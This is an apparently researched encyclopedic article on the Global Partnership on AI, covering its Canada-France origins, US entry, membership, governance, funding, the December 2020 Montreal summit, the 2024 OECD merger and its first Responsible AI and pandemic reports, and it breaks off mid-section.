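# The Global Partnership on AI's first plenary: the Montreal Summit of December 2020

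## From a Canadian and French proposal to a partnership of fifteen members

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and the experts they nominate work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. Canada chaired its first plenary, which was organised from Montreal and held online on 3 and 4 December 2020.

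Two and a half years before the summit, Canada and France had proposed a group of experts that would study AI and report on it, much as the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on the climate. The resulting partnership runs projects instead, and the United States joined only after long negotiation over what the partnership would be allowed to do.

### A study group, then a panel

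Canada and France first proposed the idea in writing on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit in Canada. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. The group would have a small permanent support structure and would independently analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information needed to understand AI and its consequences. The ministers left membership open and asked a task force to report on the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

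Prime Minister Trudeau and President Macron both had the IPCC in mind as the model, according to a news report circulated by the Dutch central government (Rijksoverheid, *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*). The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) called the plan a "GIEC-style solution", using the IPCC's French acronym. The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own, and nearly every government in the world belongs to it. The comparison therefore suggested that the partnership would also assess existing research and have a broad membership.

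In December 2018 the study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would still "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". Reporting on request fits poorly with the independence described in the June text, since it lets members choose what the panel examines. The mission had also grown beyond understanding AI, as the IPAI would "support and guide" its responsible adoption. The eight themes offered as illustrations included data access, privacy, the future of work, and "Governance, Laws and Justice". Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) reported that Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, expected both G7 and EU countries to take part.

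Canada and France set out the entry conditions in May 2019, in a draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Participants would commit to ten shared values. Several of these concerned poorer countries, and required participants to align their efforts with the UN's 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and to close digital divides "with a particular focus on developing countries and women and girls". Another required them to promote and protect democratic values, including the rule of law, the free market, freedom of the press and space for civil society, which China could hardly have agreed to. The IPCC requires nothing comparable of its members, so the comparison between the two panels already failed on membership a year before the United States agreed to join.

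By then, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, as the Canadian government announced in *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country that had neither proposed the partnership nor been listed as interested. The same release set out a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts, and most of that structure was unchanged in 2020. The government also promised a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

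The project was not launched at Biarritz. The leaders of the G7, joined by those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, gave it part of one paragraph in the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). They "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI as a Canadian and French proposal, alongside "other related initiatives". That is weaker support than in the next sentence, where they "welcome" the willingness of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, to support their work on AI. The project's name no longer included the word "panel", but the paragraph still referred to understanding and sharing multidisciplinary research results, a phrase from the IPAI drafts, so its purpose had not yet changed.

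Macron gave some of the missing details at a forum in Paris at the end of October 2019. France and Canada would each pay for a centre of expertise, and the OECD would house the secretariat. Hudson and Wallace (2019), in *The real AI challenge*, put the Canadian funding at C$15 million over five years and reported Macron's hope that the effort would produce a consensus on policy issues "such as facial recognition". The OECD was then describing the future body as a source of "long-term reflection from the scientific community" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020). GPAI was still conceived partly as a scientific panel.

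### The American objection and the American reversal

That hope was close to what the Trump administration disliked. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, told Fox News in May 2020 that his government had found the plan "overly focused on regulation", with too little attention to research, development and commercialisation. The argument was that too much regulation would hamper American innovation. Kratsios also conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, according to a Bloomberg story that the South China Morning Post published as *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

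The administration accepted common principles but objected to a standing body that might turn them into rules. In May 2019 it had joined the other OECD countries in adopting a set of AI principles, and the White House advertised this as the first time that the United States and like-minded democracies had committed to common ones.

Kratsios credited the change of mind to a year of talks and to changes in the group's scope. He told the Associated Press, in a story that Manufacturing Business Technology ran as *US Joins International AI Panel*, that the Americans had pressed hard to establish that GPAI would set no standards and make no policy. The IPAI's themes had included "Governance, Laws and Justice", but none of GPAI's four original working groups deals with law, and one deals with innovation and commercialisation. This fits the American complaint closely, but it does not prove American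 drafting, because innovation and economic growth had figured in every Canadian and French text since June 2018.

Kratsios most often cited China as the reason for joining. In an op-ed of 27 May 2020, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) reproduces in part, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and to assign colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to stay in quarantine. He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* noted that he grouped GPAI with two other projects Washington backed, the Prague Proposals on 5G security and the Blue Dot Network for infrastructure.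 He told Fox News that China "will not be able to join this organization" because it did not meet the standards of the group's principles.

Kratsios was explaining a reversal to an American audience, so his account may be partly salesmanship. But Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec, had less reason to flatter Washington and gave the same explanation. In the report that Rijksoverheid circulated, Quirion called the news "a bit surprising" after the earlier discussions and thought that China's rapid progress had convinced the Americans "that it was better to partner than play on its own". In the same report, Sarah Box of the OECD offered a more ordinary explanation, which may also be right: AI is a crowded field, and countries needed time to get comfortable with the idea.

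The G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch GPAI on 28 May 2020, at a meeting led by the United States, which held the G7 presidency that year. Their declaration, G7 (2020), is mostly about COVID-19 and does not mention China. It gives the partnership one paragraph, which includes responding to the pandemic in GPAI's initial focus. The members launched GPAI on 15 June, though some newspapers had mistaken the May agreement for the launch.

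### What the fifteen founders signed

The founding members were the European Union and fourteen countries: Canada and France, the other five members of the G7 (Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. All the countries except India and Singapore belonged to the OECD. Mexico was the only one from Latin America, and none was from Africa. Chile and South Africa, whose leaders had endorsed the Biarritz text, were not among the founders.

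The founders' commitments fill less than a page. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they undertake to support AI that is responsible and centred on people, and that respects human rights, fundamental freedoms and the democratic values they share. They refer to the OECD Recommendation on AI for what those values are. The rest of the statement covers the four working groups, early work on COVID-19, the secretariat at the OECD, the centres in Montreal and Paris, and a first plenary in Canada that December. The founders did not promise legislation, set targets or specify any funding amounts. Footnotes record that the European Union was still completing its accession and that the OECD had not finished setting up the secretariat.

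The Recommendation matters more than its brief mention suggests, because it took the place of the ten values in the IPAI draft. It contains what people usually call the OECD AI Principles, adopted in May 2019. Five are principles for AI systems and the people responsible for them:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
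- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five more are recommendations to governments on national policy and international cooperation. None is legally binding. More than 40 countries supported them by the time of the launch, according to the OECD (2020).

Borrowing this text had an advantage, since the United States had already agreed to it. The OECD also gained, because countries that join GPAI commit themselves to the values in the Principles. *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, an OECD blog post published on the day of the first meeting, said the partnership would carry them "beyond current Adherents". In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, had endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China had therefore already agreed to much the same text, so Kratsios was judging its conduct when he called it unfit to join.

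By June 2020 the design retained little of the IPCC model. The joint statement describes bridging "the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities, and the OECD expected "applied co-operation projects, pilots and experiments" that would inform its own policy analysis. Assessment appears only in a phrase about practical projects "undertaken or assessed" by the working groups. Some of the older language remained. *What is GPAI?*, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, still describes the body as a mechanism for sharing multidisciplinary research and as a global reference point.

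The exchange had an advantage, since experts can start a pilot project within months without first needing worldwide agreement on the facts. But GPAI gave up the source of the IPCC's weight, which is findings that governments accept even when they agree on little else. The United Nations has since built a body much closer to the sketch of June 2018. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and presented its first annual report in July 2026, at a UN meeting convened for all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because doing so would politicise the evidence. Under the IPAI mandate, one body was to both assess AI and guide its adoption. If the co-chairs are right, that combination would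 have run into trouble even without American objections.

### A club without China

*Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions for AI governance, explains why it may be sensible to begin with like-minded states. States that believe their vision of AI is better for the world than that of increasingly powerful rivals may reasonably pool their efforts in a dedicated institution, both to compete on equal terms and to gain an advantage that they can then use for everyone's benefit. If they do not, similar but separate bodies may multiply and fragment AI governance. GPAI's history lends this some support. Seven rich democracies needed two years, and had to narrow the remit, to agree on a body with no power to make rules. If China had joined the negotiations in the spring of 2020, with surveillance among the matters in dispute, they would probably have produced either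 no agreement or a text with little about human rights.

However, a body without China excludes the second power in AI. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. At a conference that Hudson and Wallace covered in September 2019, before GPAI existed, European and Canadian experts argued that no region could set policy on its own and that action had to be global.

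How much China's absence hurts GPAI depends on what one thinks the partnership was for. Experts can draw up a framework for sharing data, or study how AI changes jobs, without Chinese colleagues. But if that is all they do, the partnership is not governing AI, and its defenders cannot also claim that it answers China's influence over the rules. Kratsios wanted GPAI to check China without setting standards, even though, by his own account, Chinese companies were then shaping standards at the UN.

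The thin representation of poorer countries is harder to excuse, because the founders had made those countries part of their purpose. The IPAI draft singled out developing countries twice, yet India and Mexico were the only founding members usually called developing. GPAI was not alone in this. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which a few like-minded countries launch an initiative and bring in others later, ad hoc. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global Majority (roughly, the countries outside the rich West) in the field's more recent high-level meetings. It does, however, see signs of improvement in India's turn as summit host and the G20 work of Brazil and South Africa.

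China has meanwhile courted the countries left outside. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, whose workshops drew around 40 states, mainly from the Global South. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the two models by coding fifteen AI governance bodies and texts. They scored breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (a universal body) and built an index that adds the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety.

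| | Entry | Breadth | Index | Emphasis on development (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | by shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | any sovereign state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 |

Guey and colleagues read the club as accepting a smaller membership in exchange for cohesion, and WAICO as accepting "normative thinness" in exchange for breadth. The scores call for some caution because they rest on the coders' own reading of public documents, not on what each body has done, and because WAICO's come from a founding statement, while several of the others' come from negotiated legal texts. The scores also do not show that GPAI's narrowness led to WAICO, since Guey and colleagues cite earlier work on China's long-standing ambition to make rules in this field. They do suggest that, among the eight Western or like-minded bodies and texts in the sample, GPAI gave more attention to development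 than most of the others, as only GPAI and the Seoul AI summit scored above zero on it.

GPAI has responded to criticism that its membership was too narrow by admitting more members. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In a joint declaration in September 2024, Canada and France counted 29 members and welcomed the prospect of more from "emerging and developing economies" (Government of Canada, 2024). By 2026, GPAI had grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

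The figure makes the reply look somewhat stronger than it is. GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI in July 2024, and much of the later growth came from OECD members that joined through the merger. Only eight of the 46 members joined from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, does not fit easily among the "like-minded democracies" that Kratsios described, which suggests that the test of values has become looser than it sounded in 2020. A new member must still adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay €20,000 a year. China and Russia remain outside, and admission requires the consensus of all existing members, including the United States.

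## How the partnership was run and what happened at the summit

Governments chose the questions that GPAI's experts worked on, and each group had its own bodies and support staff. Every member sat on the Council, at the level of minister or deputy minister. The Council set GPAI's direction and made the final decisions, including who could join. The Steering Committee turned that direction into work plans and had five seats for governments and six for people from outside government, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). All the experts belonged to the experts plenary, which elected its own chair and met at least once a year. They did most of their work in the four working groups (on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization) and in a temporary subgroup on AI and the pandemic. A secretariat at the OECD supported the Council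 and the Steering Committee, while centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris supported the experts.

### How work passed between governments and experts

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), revised with the Council's approval two years after the summit, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A working group proposed a project to the Steering Committee, which combined the proposals into an annual work plan and sent it to the member governments for approval. At least three experts then led each project and sent drafts to the governments for comment, but only the project leads had to approve the final text. The experts plenary reviewed it before it reached the ministers, whose role was to welcome and discuss it. Governments therefore had much more control over which subjects the experts studied than over their conclusions.

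In the first round, however, the working groups wrote their reports before the Council had met, working from the four themes in the founders' joint statement. They presented the reports at the summit. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the summit formally set up both the Council and the Steering Committee. The Council first met on 4 December 2020, and at that meeting the ministers gave the working groups their first operational guidelines, according to the Italian Government's *Minister Pisano participated in the first international meeting of GPAI* (2020).

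The first experts were either designated by the founding member governments or recommended by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The OECD's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025) describes this process for the Responsible AI group and says its experts "act with full independence". GPAI's *Expert participation* likewise says that experts represent neither their country nor their employer. The experts volunteered six to eight hours a month. As of 30 November 2020, the Responsible AI group had 30 members in 17 countries; 63% of the members were academics and 17% worked in the private sector. None was based in Africa, and the group wanted more people from the Global South.

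Experts who act independently may still owe their place to a government that liked their views. Before GPAI existed, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) had urged that the panel be shielded from undue influence. GPAI responded by letting experts nominate themselves. It accepted 15 of them in 2021, after the two centres ran a competition, and the 2022 terms allowed for as many self-nominated experts as government nominees. This only partly addressed the objection, because the Council still approved every appointment. Under the 2022 terms, a single government could also stop a project from taking significant outside money or support through the centres.

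Under its terms, GPAI "will not work on issues of national defence" and concentrates on applying the OECD AI Principles, leaving high-level norms and policy to others. Membership creates no legal obligations. In its report on the summit, The Canadian Press (2020) listed the use of AI in war, a subject outside GPAI's remit, among the concerns behind the slow move towards international cooperation.

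### Two centres and who paid for them

The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, the pandemic subgroup, and the experts plenary. It now goes by its French acronym, CEIMIA, but often appears as ICEMAI in English documents from 2020. The Paris centre, at the French digital research institute Inria, supported the other two groups.

Montréal International, an agency that promotes the city region to foreign investors and organisations, led the creation of CEIMIA. Quebec and the federal government funded the centre. Quebec had announced a C$5 million grant in March 2018 to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there, according to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*. That was three months before Canada and France proposed anything in writing. The federal government promised up to C$10 million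 over five years for the centre and GPAI, which together with Quebec's grant makes up the C$15 million that Hudson and Wallace reported. A memorandum with Ottawa, modelled on their agreement about UNESCO, also allowed Quebec to recommend experts to the working groups.

Montreal's interest in hosting the centre was partly commercial. The same launch announcement cites Canada's 850 AI start-ups and the more than C$900 million in foreign investment that the city's AI sector had received since 2017. This interest helps explain why Canada wanted GPAI's expert work done in Montreal rather than at the OECD. France likewise paid for the Paris centre itself.

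The centres planned meetings, ran the experts' elections and hired outside help. The experts were volunteers with a day's work a month to spare, so they could hardly write long studies unaided. In the OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance*, for example, the Data Governance group announced a competitive tender for a partner to help it study the role of data in AI, including harms from collecting data or giving access to it. The Montreal centre also organised the summit.

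### 3 and 4 December 2020

The launch announcement had placed the first experts plenary in Montreal, but the pandemic moved it online. More than 200 experts took part, including some from outside the working groups. Fourteen ministerial-level participants from nine countries joined them, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, opened the event as the first chair of the Council.

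The speeches by Trudeau and Macron were part of the programme on 4 December, although GPAI's website dates them to the 3rd. The Canadian Press reported that Trudeau spoke "on Friday", which was 4 December, and the broadcaster CPAC gives the same date in *PM Trudeau Speaks at Inaugural Global Summit on AI* (2020). UNESCO also reported that the two leaders opened the Council's first meeting that day, in an account published by India Education Diary as *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The website probably uses the summit's start date.

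In *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*, Trudeau (2020) cited BlueDot, a Toronto company that used AI to spot and track COVID-19 early, as an example of what the technology could do. He admitted that governments hesitate to create new multilateral bodies while they are trying to reform the old ones. He praised the desire of like-minded countries, companies and scientists to "figure out the rules" that would protect citizens. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) insisted that innovation and trust had to advance together. He warned of mass surveillance, discrimination and disinformation, and said that progress would need changes in behaviour and "sometimes regulation too".

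The United States, which had just won a seat on the Steering Committee, insisted that GPAI should set no standards. Talk of rules fit poorly with that position, although neither leader said that GPAI itself would regulate anything.

Joanna Shields, the experts' own chair, told them something similar. She had worked for Google, AOL and Facebook and had been Britain's minister for internet safety. In her opening speech, *Why This Matters*, Shields (2020) argued that the technology industry had built no frameworks to govern its platforms before the damage was done. She said GPAI should do better by embedding "the frameworks, the standards and the principles as we go". She hoped GPAI would become the leading global voice on these issues, and told the experts that their work had to lead to "tangible action". One of her examples was using AI to find treatments for the thousands of diseases that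 have none, which was also the business of BenevolentAI, the company she then ran.

The five governments on the new Steering Committee were Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, all G7 members. India and Mexico had no seat, although GPAI had promised in its *General Introduction* (2020), a slide deck from two weeks earlier, to take "particular account" of emerging and developing countries. The 2022 terms corrected this by reserving one government seat for such a country. Five of the six non-government seats went to Shields and representatives of science, industry, civil society and labour. The sixth, meant for an international organisation, went to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

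The Council also agreed to admit Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, which brought the membership to 19. Of the four, only Brazil made the group less rich or less European. UNESCO became an observer on the Council and the Steering Committee, the only international institution other than the OECD to do so. Its assistant director-general, Gabriela Ramos, offered to help GPAI find members in Africa. She also asked the members to coordinate with the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was drafting as a global standard. GPAI had agreed not to produce texts of this kind itself.

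### The objections to the design

Andrew Wyckoff criticized this structure in *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024). His main complaint was that participants never agreed on what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy in other forums and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. According to Wyckoff, the confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs.

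The speeches of December 2020 support the first half of this diagnosis. An expert who heard Trudeau speak of rules and Shields speak of standards could reasonably have expected to help write them. According to the slide deck, the partners would together "shape the global agenda". But the lack of binding power was deliberate, because it was a condition of American membership. Wyckoff himself defends informal bodies of like-minded countries because they can act quickly and prepare wider agreements. He cites the G7 meetings of 2016 and 2017, which led to the OECD AI Principles.

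Overlap with the OECD was harder to defend. The OECD already had its own network of AI experts, which helped to produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents while GPAI was getting established. GPAI responded in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its experts would do scientific and technical work, while the OECD would lead on policy and benefit from the evidence. The 2022 terms invited the OECD into every working group to prevent duplication, but also required every publication to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD. The disclaimer must have made the arrangement harder for outsiders to follow.

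Although hosting the secretariat at the OECD duplicated some of that organization's work, it also helped to bring in the United States, GPAI's most important member. A news story carried by ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank with technology executives on its board, cited officials who said that the United States decided to join only once it was clear that the OECD would be the host. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought Washington judged it "better to be inside the tent influencing its efforts than outside".

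Wyckoff also blamed the two centres. Because Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work, other members thought the two founders were in control and felt little ownership. Governments also find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI had let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover. He said a new international body needs a minimum of US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

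The total may not have been far below that. Canada and Quebec together had promised up to C$3 million a year. By 2024 each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000, or about €1.6 million a year if all 29 paid. Together these come to roughly US$4 million a year, not counting anything France spent in Paris. The bigger problem was that the money was held in separate national funds and most members' share was voluntary. GPAI tried to fix this in its 2022 terms, which asked members to fund the secretariat in equal shares, provided for a common pool of seed money for projects, and allowed national institutes in other countries to support projects too.

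Wyckoff is not neutral about GPAI. According to his Brookings profile, he was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, and he concludes that the OECD's work, which he used to oversee, was better than GPAI's rival effort. His essay also dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early. But GPAI's own papers support much of what he wrote about its finances and administration.

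### From Canada's chairmanship to the OECD

Canada held the chair for most of 2021. In June, Bains's successor, François-Philippe Champagne, led a Council meeting on priorities such as climate change, health and human rights (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021*). France took over at the Paris summit in November, as Macron had announced in Montreal.

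The hosting arrangement was the first part of the structure to break down. It depended on a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that expired in December 2023. The members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed, as GPAI (2024) acknowledged in the concept note for its merger with the OECD's AI work. They extended the old arrangement by six months and set up a small group to choose between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with it. In March 2024 they chose the merger. Ministers received the final text on 26 June and had two days to object, and the extension expired on 30 June.

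The merger was then announced in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The OECD (2024) said it would pool expertise and connect policy development with research, among 44 countries "on an equal footing". This describes the aim fairly but omits the failed negotiations and the expiring contract. The concept note stated the practical motives more openly, including lower costs and the end of "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". For members outside the OECD, the €20,000 annual fee is well under half of the old contribution.

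The merger also changed the balance between governments and experts:

| | GPAI under the 2022 terms | GPAI after the 2024 merger |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the steering body | half the seats, with votes | seats, but the body takes no decisions |
| Approval of experts' reports | by the experts leading the project | by the governments |
| Government decisions | usually by two-thirds majority | by consensus |

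A report now needs the consent of every member government before it can carry the GPAI name. The centres and experts can still publish outside the official programme under a separate, affiliated brand, but they get no money from the partnership's budget for it. In return, the experts have a direct route into the OECD's policy work, which many of them had wanted from the start. Wyckoff saw this arrangement as the solution to GPAI's confused mission. It is less reassuring for anyone who shared *Nature*'s concern about undue influence, because governments can now block conclusions as well as choose subjects.

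By 2026 GPAI had more than 500 experts, up from the 100 to 150 it described in 2021. The plenary, once a meeting of experts, is now a twice-yearly meeting of governments and the main working body. The Council still brings ministers together, but in February 2026 it met alongside a larger event, the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to the OECD.

The centres in Montreal and Paris stayed open after the merger, and Tokyo has a third. CEIMIA has kept operating beyond the five years of funding that the Canadian government first promised, and now describes itself as a "neutral broker" between governments, companies and civil society. When Canada published its "AI for All" strategy in June 2026, CEIMIA (2026) welcomed it and offered to help implement it with tools it had tested internationally.

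## The first reports on responsible AI and on AI in the pandemic

The Responsible AI group had four months between its first meeting and the summit. Canada and France had invited the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila to chair it. Bengio founded the Mila institute in Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Chatila directed a robotics institute at Sorbonne University. Most of the group's 30 members were academics, and a few worked for companies that build AI, including OpenAI, DeepMind and IBM. In all, 14 members came from technical fields and 16 from the humanities and social sciences.

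The members first met on 31 July 2020 and settled on a project on 25 August. Bengio and Chatila's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* described it as groundwork that would catalogue existing efforts to make AI responsible, analyse the promising ones and propose new ones. With CEIMIA's support, the group put the work out to tender in September and received nine bids. A committee of nine members judged them in two rounds and on 28 September chose The Future Society, a non-profit policy organisation. According to the group's report, which the OECD has republished, The Future Society started on 2 October, presented a draft on 27 October and submitted its study on 23 November.

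### From 214 initiatives to 30

The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, which the OECD reposted in 2025, lists 214 "initiatives". The word covers almost any deliberate attempt to change how people develop or use AI, including laws, guidelines, conferences, tools and organisations. The report sorts them into three overlapping categories: 120 deal with ethical principles, 117 with governance mechanisms such as audits and standards, and 52 with applied projects that serve the SDGs.

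More than 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, and 1.4% from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China accounted for 19 initiatives, 14 of them applied projects. These economies supplied only 3% of the initiatives on ethics and governance. The catalogue probably exaggerates the imbalance, since the analysts had gaps in their language coverage, including African, Arabic and South-East Asian languages. But the imbalance fits the wider pattern in which rich countries write most of the guidance on AI.

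The Future Society narrowed the list in three steps. It first scored each initiative from 0 to 5 on two criteria, potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives and diversity and inclusiveness, and dropped those with fewer than 7 points out of 10, which left 64. It then gathered more information on these and scored them again, adding two criteria, effectiveness (including alignment with the SDGs and the OECD AI Principles) and maturity (including the potential for wider adoption). It kept the 35 with more than 15 points out of 20. Finally, it removed five that closely resembled a higher-scoring initiative.

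The remaining 30 included a free Finnish online course about AI, a Mexican programme that screens diabetics for eye disease, and the OECD Recommendation itself. The study also covered work from outside GPAI's membership, such as a white paper on AI standards from an institute within China's industry ministry. One of the two African entries came from Insilico Medicine, a company based in Hong Kong.

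The scores measured how well an initiative suited GPAI more than whether it worked. Most initiatives were too new to have results, so most of the 23 indicators covered resources and activities, such as the team's make-up. Much of the information came from the initiatives themselves, 25 of which answered a questionnaire. The entry on Insilico, for example, repeats the company's suggestion that its AI could halve the cost of medical treatment within a couple of years.

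The two rounds of scoring also agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement). The Future Society took this as support for the first round, but the support is weak because the rounds shared two criteria. Only the 64 initiatives that passed the first round received a second score, though, and comparing only high scorers tends to lower the correlation. Even so, the first round removed about 150 initiatives based on little information, and some of them would probably have done well in the second.

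### Three areas and five committees

The Future Society proposed four areas for action and nine recommendations:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Put resources into the most pressing global issues | 1. Choose priorities regularly, by impact, urgency, feasibility and relevance to GPAI<br>2. Create a committee for each priority |
| Design initiatives for impact | 3. Agree internationally on what responsible AI means and how to measure it<br>4. Develop a common method for assessing impact |
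| Strengthen the field | 5. Create a committee on governance<br>6. Help initiatives coordinate<br>7. Build policymakers' capacity to govern AI |
| Champion diversity and inclusion | 8. Develop and spread good practice<br>9. Work with international organisations to gather the views of marginalised groups and the Global South |

The group called three of the areas "especially pertinent" and took one recommendation from each: the committees on priority issues, the committee on governance, and good practice on diversity. It left out designing for impact. The omission was understandable, because an international agreement defining responsible AI would have come close to the standard-setting that the United States had ruled out, and the OECD was already working on its own classification of AI systems. But that area addressed one of the study's more useful findings, that many initiatives had no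 clear way to tell whether they were making progress.

The group planned five committees for the following months:

- **Drug discovery and open science** would look at how to organise and license AI-assisted research so that it met public health needs, such as treatments for resistant infections, on terms that poor countries could afford.
- **Climate change** would look for practical ways to use AI against climate change, such as making renewable energy more productive, and for ways to measure and reduce the environmental cost of machine learning.
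- **Education** would define joint projects on AI in teaching and lifelong learning, on fair access to it, and on training students to use AI responsibly.
- **Social media** would draw up principles for how much manipulation is acceptable in advertising and on social media, and later help to develop tools that detect fake news and bias.
- **Governance** would support the other four and could work on ways to certify, assess and audit AI systems.

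It is hard to tell how much the study shaped this plan. The co-chairs raised the idea of new committees on 5 October, three days after The Future Society started work and three weeks before its first draft. The study credits the group with identifying the four issues that needed committees. Because the study was at least partly repeating the group's own ideas, it is weak evidence that these issues were the most pressing. The group also chose subjects that its members were interested in and willing to explore, which is a sensible test for unpaid experts but not the systematic process in the first recommendation.

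### The pandemic catalogue

The founders had asked for early work on COVID-19, so the Responsible AI group formed a pandemic subgroup in the summer of 2020. Its chairs were Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Paul Suetens, an emeritus professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. Most of its 21 members were technical specialists who applied AI to medicine. The subgroup first met on 20 August, received five bids to carry out its own study and chose The Future Society on 5 October. The Future Society delivered this study and the Responsible AI group's study on the same day.

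*Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, the study GPAI published for the summit, lists 93 initiatives: 65 AI tools and applications, 19 platforms for sharing data or speeding up research, 8 ethical and policy frameworks, and 1 governance mechanism. Sixty worked at the level of society, for example by forecasting outbreaks or tracing contacts. Another 18 were clinical, and 15 supported biological research.

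The Future Society set aside the frameworks and the governance mechanism. Two pairs of assessors, drawn from AI policy researchers and medical experts, then scored each of the 84 tools and platforms from 1 to 5 for relevance to this and future pandemics, and again for availability, adoption and feasibility combined. The 30 with the highest scores made the shortlist. The analysts also grouped the initiatives by function, looked for functions that none of the 30 covered, and added six more high scorers to fill the gaps, but the shortlist still had nothing for treating patients in hospital.

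The analysts then assessed the 36 in writing on those two criteria and four others: diversity and inclusiveness, credibility, interoperability (how well a tool works with other systems), and GPAI's potential to make a difference. One of the 36 was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The analysts found it relevant because such predictions can help researchers understand a disease, and available because DeepMind had published predicted structures for six coronavirus proteins. They could not tell whether disadvantaged regions would benefit. They judged its credibility by the reputations of DeepMind and the biologists it worked with, and noted that the results came in a standard format. DeepMind's team needed virologists to advise on which proteins to study and to comment on the predictions, and the analysts thought GPAI could help arrange this.

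This was practical advice, but the assessors did not record how accurate the predictions were. Other entries had firmer evidence. One system, which combined chest scans with symptoms and other patient data, correctly identified 17 of 25 infected patients whose scans looked normal. Radiologists had classed all 25 as negative.

The Future Society had also planned to assess whether the initiatives complied with data rules and aligned with the OECD AI Principles, on which GPAI was founded. It dropped both criteria because many initiatives were too new or had published too little. The subgroup had asked how the tools put responsible research into practice, but The Future Society could not systematically test them against the OECD principles.

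### Success factors, obstacles and a vote

The analysts found four "key enabling factors" among the promising initiatives:

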